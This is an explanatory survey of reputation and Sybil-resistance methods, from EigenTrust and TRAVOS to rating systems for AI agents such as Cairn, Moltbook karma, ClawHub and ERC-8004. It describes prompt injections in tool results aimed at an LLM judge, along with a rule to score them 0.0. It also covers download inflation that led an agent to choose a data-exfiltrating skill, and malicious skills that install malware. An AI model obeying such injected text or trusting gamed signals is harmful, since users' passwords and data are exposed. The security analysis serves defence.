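Half of C's vote is enough to put X above two honest peers. If C trusts only A, X's score must be 0.8 times Y's and Y's must be 0.8 times X's, so both scores are zero.

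Y is useful to X even though Y has never uploaded a file. Without Y, X would trust nobody, so EigenTrust would pass X's vote to A, and X would score 0.082, the lowest in the network. By creating this one false identity, X more than doubles its score and overtakes B and C.

Adding more false identities would not increase the group's total. X and Y together have 0.308, and a thousand false peers voting only for one another would share the same total, because all their trust enters through C and a fifth of it returns to A in each round. Raising *a* to 0.5 returns the trust to A faster and lowers X's score to 0.051, while B and C each stay at 0.154. But A's score rises to 0.615, so the ranking depends much more on whom the designers chose to trust.

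### The simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust against several kinds of attack in simulated networks of roughly 60 to 200 peers. Malicious peers linked to the ten best-connected peers to see as many searches as possible. Honest peers also uploaded a fake file by mistake 5 percent of the time.

| Threat model | What the malicious peers do | Their share of the network | Result with EigenTrust |
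|---|---|---|---|
| A | Act alone and upload only fakes | 0–70% | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| B | Upload only fakes and vote for one another in a ring | 0–70% | About 10% are fake |
| C | Form a ring, but sometimes upload genuine files | 27% | Up to 28% are fake |
| D | Some upload genuine files and vote for others that upload fakes | 39% | About 5,000 fake downloads for 400–500 genuine uploads |

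EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads when malicious peers formed the ring in model B. When 40 percent of peers were malicious and suppliers were chosen at random, about 87 percent of downloads were fake. The pre-trusted peers were essential, because without them the ring greatly increased its members' scores.

In model C, attackers did the most damage when they uploaded genuine files half the time. These files earned them votes from honest peers, just as peer X's genuine files earned it a vote from peer C. Supplying genuine files works against the attackers' aim of spreading fakes, so Kamvar and colleagues counted those uploads too. The attackers in model C got about 2,500 fake files downloaded while supplying about 500 genuine ones.

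In model D, some malicious peers upload fakes, while others, which Kamvar and colleagues call spies, never upload fakes but vote for the peers that do. This division of labour was about twice as efficient. Honest peers have no reason to lower the spies' scores, and EigenTrust cannot distinguish a good supplier from a good judge of suppliers because it uses one score for both.

The results with up to 70 percent malicious peers also depend on the network computing the scores correctly. Kamvar and colleagues note that a coordinated group of more than 40 percent of the peers could sway the majority votes among score managers, but they consider such a large group unlikely unless one attacker has created thousands of identities.

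Kamvar and colleagues discuss, but do not simulate, an attack that fills the pool of peers with a score of zero. The attacker uploads one fake file from each identity, then replaces that identity with a new one. The 10 percent of downloads set aside for newcomers then go mostly to the attacker, and honest newcomers are rarely chosen. As a defense, they suggest requiring people to solve a puzzle that computers can't, such as reading distorted text, before joining. This would work poorly in a network of software agents, because the honest agents couldn't solve the puzzle either.

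"The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" acknowledges that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends one virus in every hundred uploads. The peer's ninety-nine good ratings easily outweigh the bad one, even if the virus wiped somebody's disk.

### Douceur's argument about false identities

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, introduced the term and argued that large networks cannot stop attackers from creating false identities without a central authority that gives each party only one identity. A computer on such a network receives only messages and keys, and must use them to determine whether two keys belong to separate parties.

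One test is to make each identity do something that one party could not do twice at once. Douceur's example is a puzzle. The tester sends a random number *y*, and the other side must find *x* and *z* such that

hash(*x*, *y*, *z*) ends in *n* zeros

when written in binary. The only known way to solve it is to try many values, and each additional zero doubles the expected work. The tester needs just one hash to check the answer.

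Douceur proves that requiring a puzzle for each new identity limits false identities only to a degree. If the puzzle is easy enough for the weakest honest computer, a party with a thousand times its resources can pass as a thousand parties. The tester must also test everyone at the same time, or an attacker can solve one puzzle, register an identity and use the same processor for the next, without limit.

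Newcomers could instead get existing members to vouch for them. If the network requires five members to vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who controls five accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. In a network of 1,000 honest computers that run their tests at different times, even a weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and end up with 200 accepted identities.

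A network without an authority would therefore have to meet three conditions:

- all parties have nearly equal resources
- everyone tests all the identities at the same time
- the number of vouchers required is greater than the number of faulty or malicious parties in the whole network

The limits on each test are mathematical results. Douceur's claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgment about practice, but it is convincing for a network that includes both phones and data centres.

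Douceur adds that some systems implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses. The Agent Name Service depends on domain registration, but one person can buy forty domains, so it does not provide the one-to-one match between people and identities that Douceur's argument requires. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he offers no method for ensuring such a match. In practice, somebody has to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive.

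### Why symmetric scores fail

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that when a network can't exclude false identities, no symmetric score can ensure that nobody has a reason to create them. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of trust between peers, not on their names. PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric in its basic form, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers.

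In the proof, an attacker near the bottom of a network's ranking creates a false peer for every real one and makes the false peers trust one another in the same pattern as the real ones. The network then has two identical halves, and a symmetric score must be the same for matching peers in each, so the copy of the top-ranked peer scores as much as the original. The attacker owns that copy and therefore ties for first place, even though no honest peer has trusted any of the copies.

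A complete copy is rarely necessary. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), the theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one identity. For every symmetric score, there is some network in which one extra identity helps, though it may not help in every network.

Pre-trusted peers break the symmetry because a copy of A would not be pre-trusted, so X and Y score zero when no honest peer trusts them. But Y lifted X above B and C, which shows that asymmetry alone is not enough. *Web3Recommend* (2023) likewise concludes that EigenTrust needs an initial group of trusted peers and is still vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

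### When flow-based scores resist

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric scores resist inflation by false identities. These scores start from the peer asking and rate every other peer by the paths of trust that lead to it. Trust can reach an attacker's false identities only through links that honest peers have given to the attacker's group. The score resists inflation if lengthening a path never increases its value and splitting it into parallel paths never increases the total.

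Maximum flow meets this condition. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and a peer's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the asker. If honest peers have given an attacker links with a total capacity of 3, no false identity behind the attacker can score more than 3, however much trust the false peers declare in one another.

The attacker may still be able to improve its rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose an asker trusts peer V by 3 and peer W by 2, and V trusts W by 2. W gets 2 directly and 2 through V, so its score is 4, while V's score is 3. If V withdraws its trust in W, W's score drops to 2 and V ranks above it.

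Loiseau writes in his slides that maximum flow protects scores but not ranks, while *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) says it protects both. The example supports Loiseau. He also lists PathRank, which ranks peers by their shortest path from the asker and does protect both. V can't use the same trick against PathRank, because if the shortest path to W runs through V, V is already closer to the asker and ranks higher.

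Stannat and colleagues object to maximum flow for a different reason. It limits each identity's score separately, so a hundred false peers behind an attacker with a score of 3 can each score 3 as well. If members of a network do favours for peers in proportion to their scores, the attacker could collect a hundred times what it earned. EigenTrust has the opposite weakness in the five-peer example, where the false peers' total score is fixed but one of them can still rise in the ranking.

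All these methods become less useful as attackers gain more links from honest peers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that two well-known defences, SybilGuard and SybilRank, assume that only a few such links exist. In the five-peer network, C's vote for X was the only such link. An agent that gives a good rating after every small, successful download could easily create many more.

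### TidalTrust and the asker's own contacts

When a trust score starts from the asker, two askers can get different scores for the same provider. One example is TidalTrust, designed for social networks, from Jennifer Golbeck's 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland. People rate how much they trust their contacts from 1 to 10. If the asker has not rated a stranger, the program searches through the asker's contacts, then their contacts, until it finds people who have, using only the shortest chains that reach them.

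TidalTrust then ignores weak chains. It sets the highest threshold that still leaves at least one chain from the asker to someone who has rated the stranger, and keeps only links at or above it. Each person on the way estimates their trust in the stranger as a weighted average of their remaining contacts' answers:

*tᵢₛ* = Σⱼ *tᵢⱼtⱼₛ* / Σⱼ *tᵢⱼ*

Here *i* is the person making the estimate, *s* is the stranger and *j* runs over those contacts.

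Suppose the potter's agent gives one contact, Dora, a 10 and another, Emil, an 8. Neither knows the translator. Dora has a contact she rates 8, who gives the translator a 9, and Emil has a contact he rates 9, who gives the translator a 6. The weakest link in each chain is 8, so TidalTrust keeps both chains. The agent's estimate is (10 × 9 + 8 × 6) / 18, or about 7.7. A third contact, whom the agent rates 3, might know forty people who give the translator a 10, but TidalTrust would ignore them all, so forty false accounts there would not change the estimate.

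Golbeck tested the idea on FilmTrust, a website where people rated films and also rated how far they trusted their friends' taste in films. The site predicted what a user would think of a film by averaging the ratings of the people that user trusted most, giving more weight to those with higher trust ratings. Overall, these predictions were no more accurate than the film's plain average rating, but they were more accurate when the user's opinion was far from the average.

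This result makes sense, because there is no single correct rating for a film. Someone who hates a popular musical gets little help from the crowd's ratings but may have friends who hate it too. But a corrupted file is corrupted for everyone who downloads it, so a global score can use everybody's experience. A translator falls in between. A mistranslated return period is wrong for every client, but clients may reasonably differ on whether the translator's style is too formal.

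An agent can combine the two approaches. Kamvar and colleagues suggest mixing the global list of scores with a peer's own votes:

***t****ₚₑᵣₛₒₙₐₗ* = *d****t*** + (1 − *d*)***c***

where *d* lies between 0 and 1. A peer that got bad files from a popular supplier could then avoid it.

The drawback of a personal score is that it may be unavailable for many strangers. *MeritRank* (2022) explains that such a score is positive only if a path leads from the asker to the stranger. TidalTrust cannot score a translator whom nobody in the asker's extended network has rated, and it cannot score anyone for an asker without contacts.

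### Personal scores from agents' payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured both this cost and the resistance to attack in a real market. Their data covered 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days through x402, a system software agents use to pay for online services in digital currency. The method needs no ratings, which matters because few agents leave any. Researchers have also found Sybil attacks on the ERC-8004 register.

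Anduin treats payments as links. Suppose the potter's agent has paid an exchange-rate site $4 in the past 90 days, and another buyer has paid $8 to the same site and $8 to a translator. In Anduin's simplest version, the translator's rating is the maximum flow from the potter's agent to the translator, which is $4.

A dishonest translator could set up a thousand fake buyers and pay itself through them, which costs only transaction fees. But these buyers have no connection to the potter's agent until they pay a provider the agent already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the rating fake buyers create can't exceed the amount they pay such providers, no matter how many fake buyers there are. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the agent already uses and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. The limit therefore doesn't cover the advantage a bad translator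 gets from having some real customers.

They tested three versions of Anduin on 813 buyers that later tried a new provider. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to be ranked first for all 813.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of reaching first place |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who has paid the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 |
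| Count only buyers that share a provider with the asker | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, simplest version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, most accurate version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The simplest version, pure maximum flow, often gives several providers the same score, because no score can exceed what the asker has spent. The most accurate version relaxes that limit when several buyers have paid the same provider. It predicts purchases about as well as counting buyers that share a provider, but costs 23 times as much to manipulate.

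The $8,259 is about a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent. But an attacker interested only in the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, could reach first place for $291. The true cost may be lower still if the attacker has a use for the services it buys. The accuracy test shows only which provider a buyer chose next, not whether that provider did good work.

All 813 of these buyers had a payment history, but Anduin could not always find a path to the provider they chose next. Using 15 days of payments, it found one for 70.5 percent of buyers, and using 90 days, it found one for 90.7 percent. A buyer that has never paid anyone gets no ratings, and a new provider has none until a buyer with a suitable connection tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers. Whoever compiles that list has much the same influence over new buyers as the pre-trusted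 peers have in EigenTrust.

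## Cairn, where AI agents rate the tools and data they use

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* that agents waste effort by each finding out for themselves which tools are no longer maintained and which sites publish outdated figures. Cairn collects agents' ratings of websites, tools and other agents in one log on its own server, whereas ERC-8004 puts ratings on a blockchain. Unlike Anduin, Cairn gives everyone the same score for a provider, so even a new agent can look one up.

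### The beta model

Cairn's formula is a variant of one that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online markets. If a provider has had *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its score is

*score* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A provider with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The formula adds one good and one bad outcome to every provider's record, so a newcomer scores 0.5, and a single good job raises that to 0.67 instead of 1.

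The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is, given the counts. The score is the average of this distribution. The curve is flat when there are no outcomes and narrows as they accumulate, so an agent can also see from its width how uncertain a score is.

An outcome can be partly good. If a translation is accurate but late, the potter's agent might count it as half a good outcome and half a bad one. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to ratings of expensive jobs, so that trivial jobs don't influence the score too much.

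Providers change, so old ratings should count for less. The 2002 model multiplies the earlier counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new rating arrives. A provider that gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones scores 0.5 without forgetting and 0.14 with a factor of 0.9.

The model can also discount ratings from raters with poor reputations. A good rating counts as 0.63 of a rating if the rater has five good ratings of its own and no bad ones, and as nothing if the rater is new. Like EigenTrust, this assumes that good traders also rate others honestly. Jøsang and Ismail themselves describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales.

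### What silence does to a score

Cairn keeps the two imaginary starting outcomes but lets ratings fade with time, whether or not new ones arrive. Their weight halves every three days. Cairn then pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

*confidence* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

*final score* = *confidence* × *beta score* + (1 − *confidence*) × 0.5

Here *n* is the total weight of the ratings that remain, and the live system uses *k* = 3. Suppose a translator has just received ten perfect ratings and two of the worst possible, and then nobody rates it again:

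| Days since the last rating | Good ratings left | Bad ratings left | Beta score | Confidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

By default, Cairn does not recommend any provider whose confidence is below 0.3. This translator's confidence falls below 0.3 before the tenth day, but an agent that asks about the translator by name still gets its score and confidence.

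The same formula limits how much one rating can change a score. If a new entry gets a single worst rating, its beta score drops to 1/3, but the confidence is only 1/4, so the final score falls only from 0.50 to 0.458.

A half-life of three days makes sense for an online tool that can break overnight, but it keeps scores low for good services that people seldom use. A translator that gets one perfect rating a day never scores above 0.72. With one a week, its score stays below 0.56 and its confidence peaks at 0.29, so by default Cairn would never recommend it. FIRE also gave older ratings less weight, but it measured age in rounds of trading.

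### Checking, using and rating

Suppose the potter's agent wants to use a new exchange-rate site. It first asks Cairn for the site's score and can read the reasons earlier raters gave. It then fetches the rate and submits its own rating, from 1.0 for a flawless result to 0.0 for a harmful one. A rating has full weight if the agent used the site and half weight if the agent only inspected it. The agent can add separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, cost and safety.

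Chard and colleagues say that earlier reputation systems for web services never got beyond prototypes because they had too few raters. They therefore wrote an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that rates tools and data automatically. After each web search or tool call, the extension sends the request and an excerpt of the result to a small language model, the judge. The judge writes a rating, another program checks its format, and the extension submits ratings in batches.

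The excerpt may contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to award full marks. Under Cairn's scoring guide, the judge should treat any such attempt as harm and score it 0.0. This works only if the judge detects the injection and doesn't follow it.

Even when the judge notices an attack, the limit on single ratings weakens the warning. A new site that attacks its first visitor drops only to 0.458. A site that attacks one visitor in a hundred and serves the rest perfectly would score 0.97 if all the ratings were fresh, much like the peer in EigenTrust that sends an occasional virus. A cautious agent could read the reasons given with the ratings and refuse any site with a recent report of injection, but then one false report would make it refuse an honest site.

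An agent can also describe a task and ask Cairn which tool to use. Chard and colleagues tested this with 894 tasks from Cairn's records, which covered 218 tools and data sources. The tool or source the agent had used was among the first five results 65 percent of the time overall, but only 34 percent of the time when its ratings were mostly bad, because reports of failure resemble the task description less than reports of success do. So an agent that searches this way and sees no warning about a tool shouldn't assume that the tool is safe.

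### Liars in the simulations

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that hired and rated one another, with *k* = 5, and repeated each test 100 times. When raters were honest, the scores of error-prone agents differed from their true success rates by an average of 0.017.

They measured detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that are bad) and recall (the share of bad agents that the system flags).

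*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

A perfect detector gets 1. For agents that always gave wrong answers, the result depended on how the others chose whom to hire:

| How agents chose a peer | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Only from peers with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

An F1 of 0.07 means that even if every flag was correct, the system caught fewer than 4 percent of the liars. Once a liar's score fell below 0.5, nobody hired it, so it never received the further ratings needed to establish that it was a liar. The strict rule protects the agents that follow it but leaves little evidence for anyone else. Applied literally, it also shuts out honest newcomers, whose confidence is zero. EigenTrust avoids this by reserving a tenth of downloads for peers with no score.

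Cairn caught 95 percent of the simulated agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad within the simulated period. But bad ratings fade as quickly as good ones. With the live settings, the score of an agent with ten of the lowest possible ratings and no good ones rises from 0.18 back to 0.44 in nine days. In the simulation, such agents returned to the pool, were hired and cheated again before they were flagged again, so each return led to another failed job.

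Cairn had more trouble with dishonest ratings. When slanderers gave every peer the worst rating, Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents as long as the slanderers were a clear minority. As the slanderers approached half of the raters, it began to flag nearly all the honest agents. Groups that praised their own members and slandered everyone else escaped detection once they were in the majority.

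The change is sudden because an honest agent that gets many ratings ends up with a score close to the share of honest raters. Such an agent scores about 0.55 when 55 percent of raters are honest and about 0.45 when 45 percent are. Anyone who distrusts agents with scores below 0.5 will therefore start to distrust nearly all the honest ones at once.

The majority that matters is of ratings, not raters, and one party can submit many ratings. If the owner of a rival firm opened ten accounts and used each to give the translator in the table a new rating of the lowest value, the translator's score would fall from 0.73 to 0.46. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, but Chard and colleagues still call such attacks, known as Sybil attacks, a fundamental threat.

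### How TRAVOS treats unreliable witnesses

Cairn's formula doesn't factor in who wrote a rating. An agent that keeps its own records can do better by comparing what each rater told it in the past with what happened next. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a trust model built on this idea.

Under TRAVOS, an agent starts with its own experience of a provider and asks witnesses only if it has too little for a confident estimate. Each witness reports how many good and bad outcomes it has had with the provider. For example, if a witness reports that a translator did eight jobs well and two badly, the beta formula gives a score of 0.75. The agent then looks up its own dealings with providers that this witness had previously scored between 0.6 and 0.8. From those results, it calculates the probability that the true success rate after such reports lies in the same range. This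 probability is the witness's accuracy, and the lower it is, the less weight TRAVOS gives the new report.

| The agent's own results after similar reports | Witness's accuracy | What "eight good, two bad" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 7 good, 3 bad | 0.54 | 2.1 good, 0.8 bad |
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.5 good, 0.3 bad |
| 1 good, 9 bad | Below 0.001 | Almost nothing |

TRAVOS discounts reports most heavily when they claim a lot of experience. Otherwise, a liar could outweigh everyone else by inventing large numbers of outcomes. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a provider's estimate is 0.66, based on about 800 outcomes. Adding a report of 10,000 outcomes, half of them bad, without discounting it lowers the estimate to 0.51.

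A test with 20 witnesses and 101 providers compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that ignored opinions far from the average. When half of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS did at least as well as the beta system, and its estimates improved as it learned which witnesses to ignore. When all of them lied, both systems did worse than an agent that always guessed 0.5, though the lies affected TRAVOS less. The beta system did slightly better when every witness was honest but imprecise and the agent had fewer than ten past dealings with each, probably because errors in both directions cancel out.

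Learning about witnesses takes time. In one test with equal numbers of liars and honest witnesses, an agent with ten past dealings with each witness would, for a while, have done better to rely only on its own experience. With twenty, the problem disappeared. The potter needs a contract translated perhaps twice a year, so her agent would take a decade to gather that much evidence about one witness. TRAVOS also assumes that nobody's behaviour changes, so a witness could tell the truth for years and then profit from its reputation by lying.

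*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system for AI agents that also keeps ratings private. Each agent has its own beta ratings of the others and tests witnesses by comparing their reports with its current beliefs. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models, a team of two honest agents and three that tried to mislead them answered 83.0 percent of questions correctly, compared with 33.3 percent without the reputation system. So a team with a dishonest majority can still do well when agents can check things for themselves. But each agent also had a language model look for errors in the others' messages, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those checks from that of the ratings.

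### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. They can vote on one another's posts and comments, and an agent's karma is the running total of the votes it receives. Chard and colleagues tested whether karma showed which agents were worth listening to. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, use Cairn's guide to score about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters.

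The judge gave 73 percent of the agents an average score above 0.65 and about a tenth an average below 0.35. The low scorers reasoned poorly and were mostly lazy or self-promoting, but few were malicious. The judge also found 18 attempts at prompt injection.

An agent's average score was almost unrelated to its karma. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median karma was 117 in the low-scoring group and 116 in the high-scoring group.

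Because the judge was a language model, Chard and colleagues had a second one, Claude Sonnet, rescore 3,306 of the comments. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85, though they agreed less on middling comments. The scores are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, but they could still be wrong, because both models may give high scores to comments that only sound well reasoned. Nobody checked whether the high scorers made true statements or did good work for anyone.

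*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) concludes the opposite, that karma is a robust sign of trust among agents. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers. But follower count is another measure of popularity, so the two could be correlated even if karma were unrelated to quality.

Voting on Moltbook suggests why karma is so uninformative. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that, of 6.7 million comments collected from the site's first weeks, 97.3 percent had no upvotes and only 1,084 had received a downvote. The site's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the agents ignored this until upvoting became a step in the checklist they run about every half hour. This supports Cairn's decision to make rating automatic instead of asking agents to remember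 it.

### Download counts on ClawHub

Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot in its first months. Users can add abilities to it by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code, from a public site called ClawHub. The site shows each skill's download count.

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and wrote a script that added 4,000 false downloads to its count, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. The skill only displayed a message that it could have attacked the user. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* reports that developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

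A skill needed few false downloads to stand out. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,502 skills in March and found that most had between 30 and 60 downloads, while fewer than a tenth had more than 1,000.

Researchers at the security company Silverfort found another way to inflate the count that month. ClawHub normally limited how often one user could add to the count, but its programmers had publicly exposed an internal function that skipped every check. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the team published a test skill for managing email and calendars, then requested more than 20,000 downloads. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, and each time it sent the user's name and network domain to the researchers.

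They also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs and explained that the skill had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report.

Real attackers were already using the site. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Most included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was malware for stealing passwords and other data. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* reports that one publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most downloaded on the site.

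It is less clear whether the campaign faked any of its downloads. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says the attackers inflated both downloads and ratings, while Koi attributes their success to look-alike names and professional documentation. According to the paper, the download count mattered so much because anyone with a week-old account could publish and ClawHub didn't verify who they were, which left users with little except popularity to judge skills by.

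ClawHub responded by scanning skills for malicious code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked between February and May. One got past the scanners because its file had been made too large for them to examine.

Ratings based on use would improve on a download count, which never falls and doesn't measure whether a skill works. But a skill that schedules a meeting as promised while secretly sending the user's passwords elsewhere would probably still get a high rating, because Cairn's judge sees only the request and an excerpt of the result.

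## ERC-8004, a public register of ratings for AI agents

The operator of a rating server like Cairn's can alter its records or shut it down. ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents, keeps its records on a blockchain so that they don't depend on one operator. People from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). Two of its three registries have run on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks.

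A blockchain is a record that many computers keep identical copies of and add to by a shared procedure, so no single party can quietly change an old entry. Anyone can add an entry by signing it with a private key and paying a small fee (gas). Each key has an address, which works like an account number, and creating a new address is free. Blockchains also run programs, and each ERC-8004 registry is a program that applies the same rules to everyone who writes to it.

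### The three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, description and services. The entry is a token that its owner can sell. Singh warns that the ratings go with the token, so someone checking them may be looking at a record that a previous owner earned.

The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Suppose the potter's agent has hired a translator with the number 4205 and wants to give it 92.5 out of 100. Its record might look like this:

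| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | 4205 |
| Reviewer | The address of the potter's agent |
| Value | 925 |
| Decimal places | 1 |
| Tags | quality, contracts |
| Link to a file (optional) | Details of the job, perhaps with proof of payment |

A program that reads the record divides 925 by 10 to get the rating. The value can be any whole number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs an ERC-8004 explorer, points out that the range is this wide because reviewers may also record things like response times. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, and anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the translator gave a refund.

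Anyone may rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. The program can compare only addresses, so the translator's owner can still submit a rating from another address. An earlier draft also required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. In *ERC-8004*, a thread on the forum Ethereum Magicians, one team argued that this requirement discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks, since a dishonest agent could give permission to its own false clients. The deployed version no longer requires this permission.

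The Validation Registry records checks of particular pieces of work. An agent names a validator, which examines the work and responds with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job, or check a zero-knowledge proof or hardware attestation.

### Why the register has no official score

In the first version of the standard, *ERC-8004* (2025), De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis left scoring to outside services so that these services could develop more sophisticated methods. They expected specialist scoring services, networks of auditors and insurance pools to grow up around the records. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and describes its contribution as being "to make signals public and use the same schema". According to Singh, some participants in the early discussion thought a single official score would encourage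 monopoly and gaming.

This division of labour is sensible in principle, because each buyer can calculate its own score from the same records. The potter's agent needs accurate contracts, while another buyer may care mostly about speed. Either could also apply EigenTrust or a beta model to those records.

The registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings, but the caller has to specify which reviewers to include, and a new agent doesn't know any. The designers expected other people to build systems for judging reviewers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems do not yet exist.

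### What was in the registries by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files linked from these entries, as well as payments made through x402, the payment system that Anduin's data came from. They published the study in June and revised it in October, after comments from the Ethereum team.

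| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

The study's abstract describes the agents in the second row as having a live endpoint, an address where callers can reach them. But to be counted, an agent only needed a file that listed a service, so the share that would answer a call may be lower.

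More than half of the Ethereum entries have no link to a file. Most BSC entries have a valid file, but 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Some entries are empty because platforms register numbers in bulk and hand them out later. One account on Base had handed out 6,909 of its 6,975 numbers. ASPERN, a commercial tracker, has since counted 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations, of which 22 percent have a readable file.

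Few agents on Ethereum have been rated. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted agents there up to 9 June and found that about 95 percent had no recorded client.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, and a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than the manipulator can gain. They conclude that ERC-8004 ratings meet none of these conditions.

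### Ratings on different scales

On Base, 764 ratings were above 100. Of these, 730 were tagged "revenues", so those 730 were probably amounts of money. A buyer can filter them out by tag, but some reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" ranged from 3 to 100, apparently because some reviewers were scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. Ratings tagged "reachable" are meant to be 1 for yes or 0 for no, but some reviewers entered numbers as high as 65.

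When ratings on different scales are averaged together, a positive report can lower an agent's score. If an agent has four quality ratings of 90 and somebody adds a 1 to confirm that it is reachable, its average falls to 72.2. Buyers of reputation reports in the ART competition had a similar problem.

Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that defines each tag's unit, its permitted range and whether a higher number is better. The registry would reject values outside the range, and one standard tag would hold overall ratings. Some developers already do part of this themselves. Quicknode's explorer, for instance, calculates its score only from values between 0 and 100 with approved tags. A shared list would take little effort and would make honest ratings comparable, but it wouldn't prevent dishonest raters from giving an undeserved 100.

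### How one rating can move an average

Without a fixed range, a single reviewer can set an agent's average to almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and somebody adds a rating of *v*, the new mean is

(*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1)

To make this equal a target *τ*, the reviewer submits

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero. An attacker could offset any additional honest ratings by submitting a more negative number.

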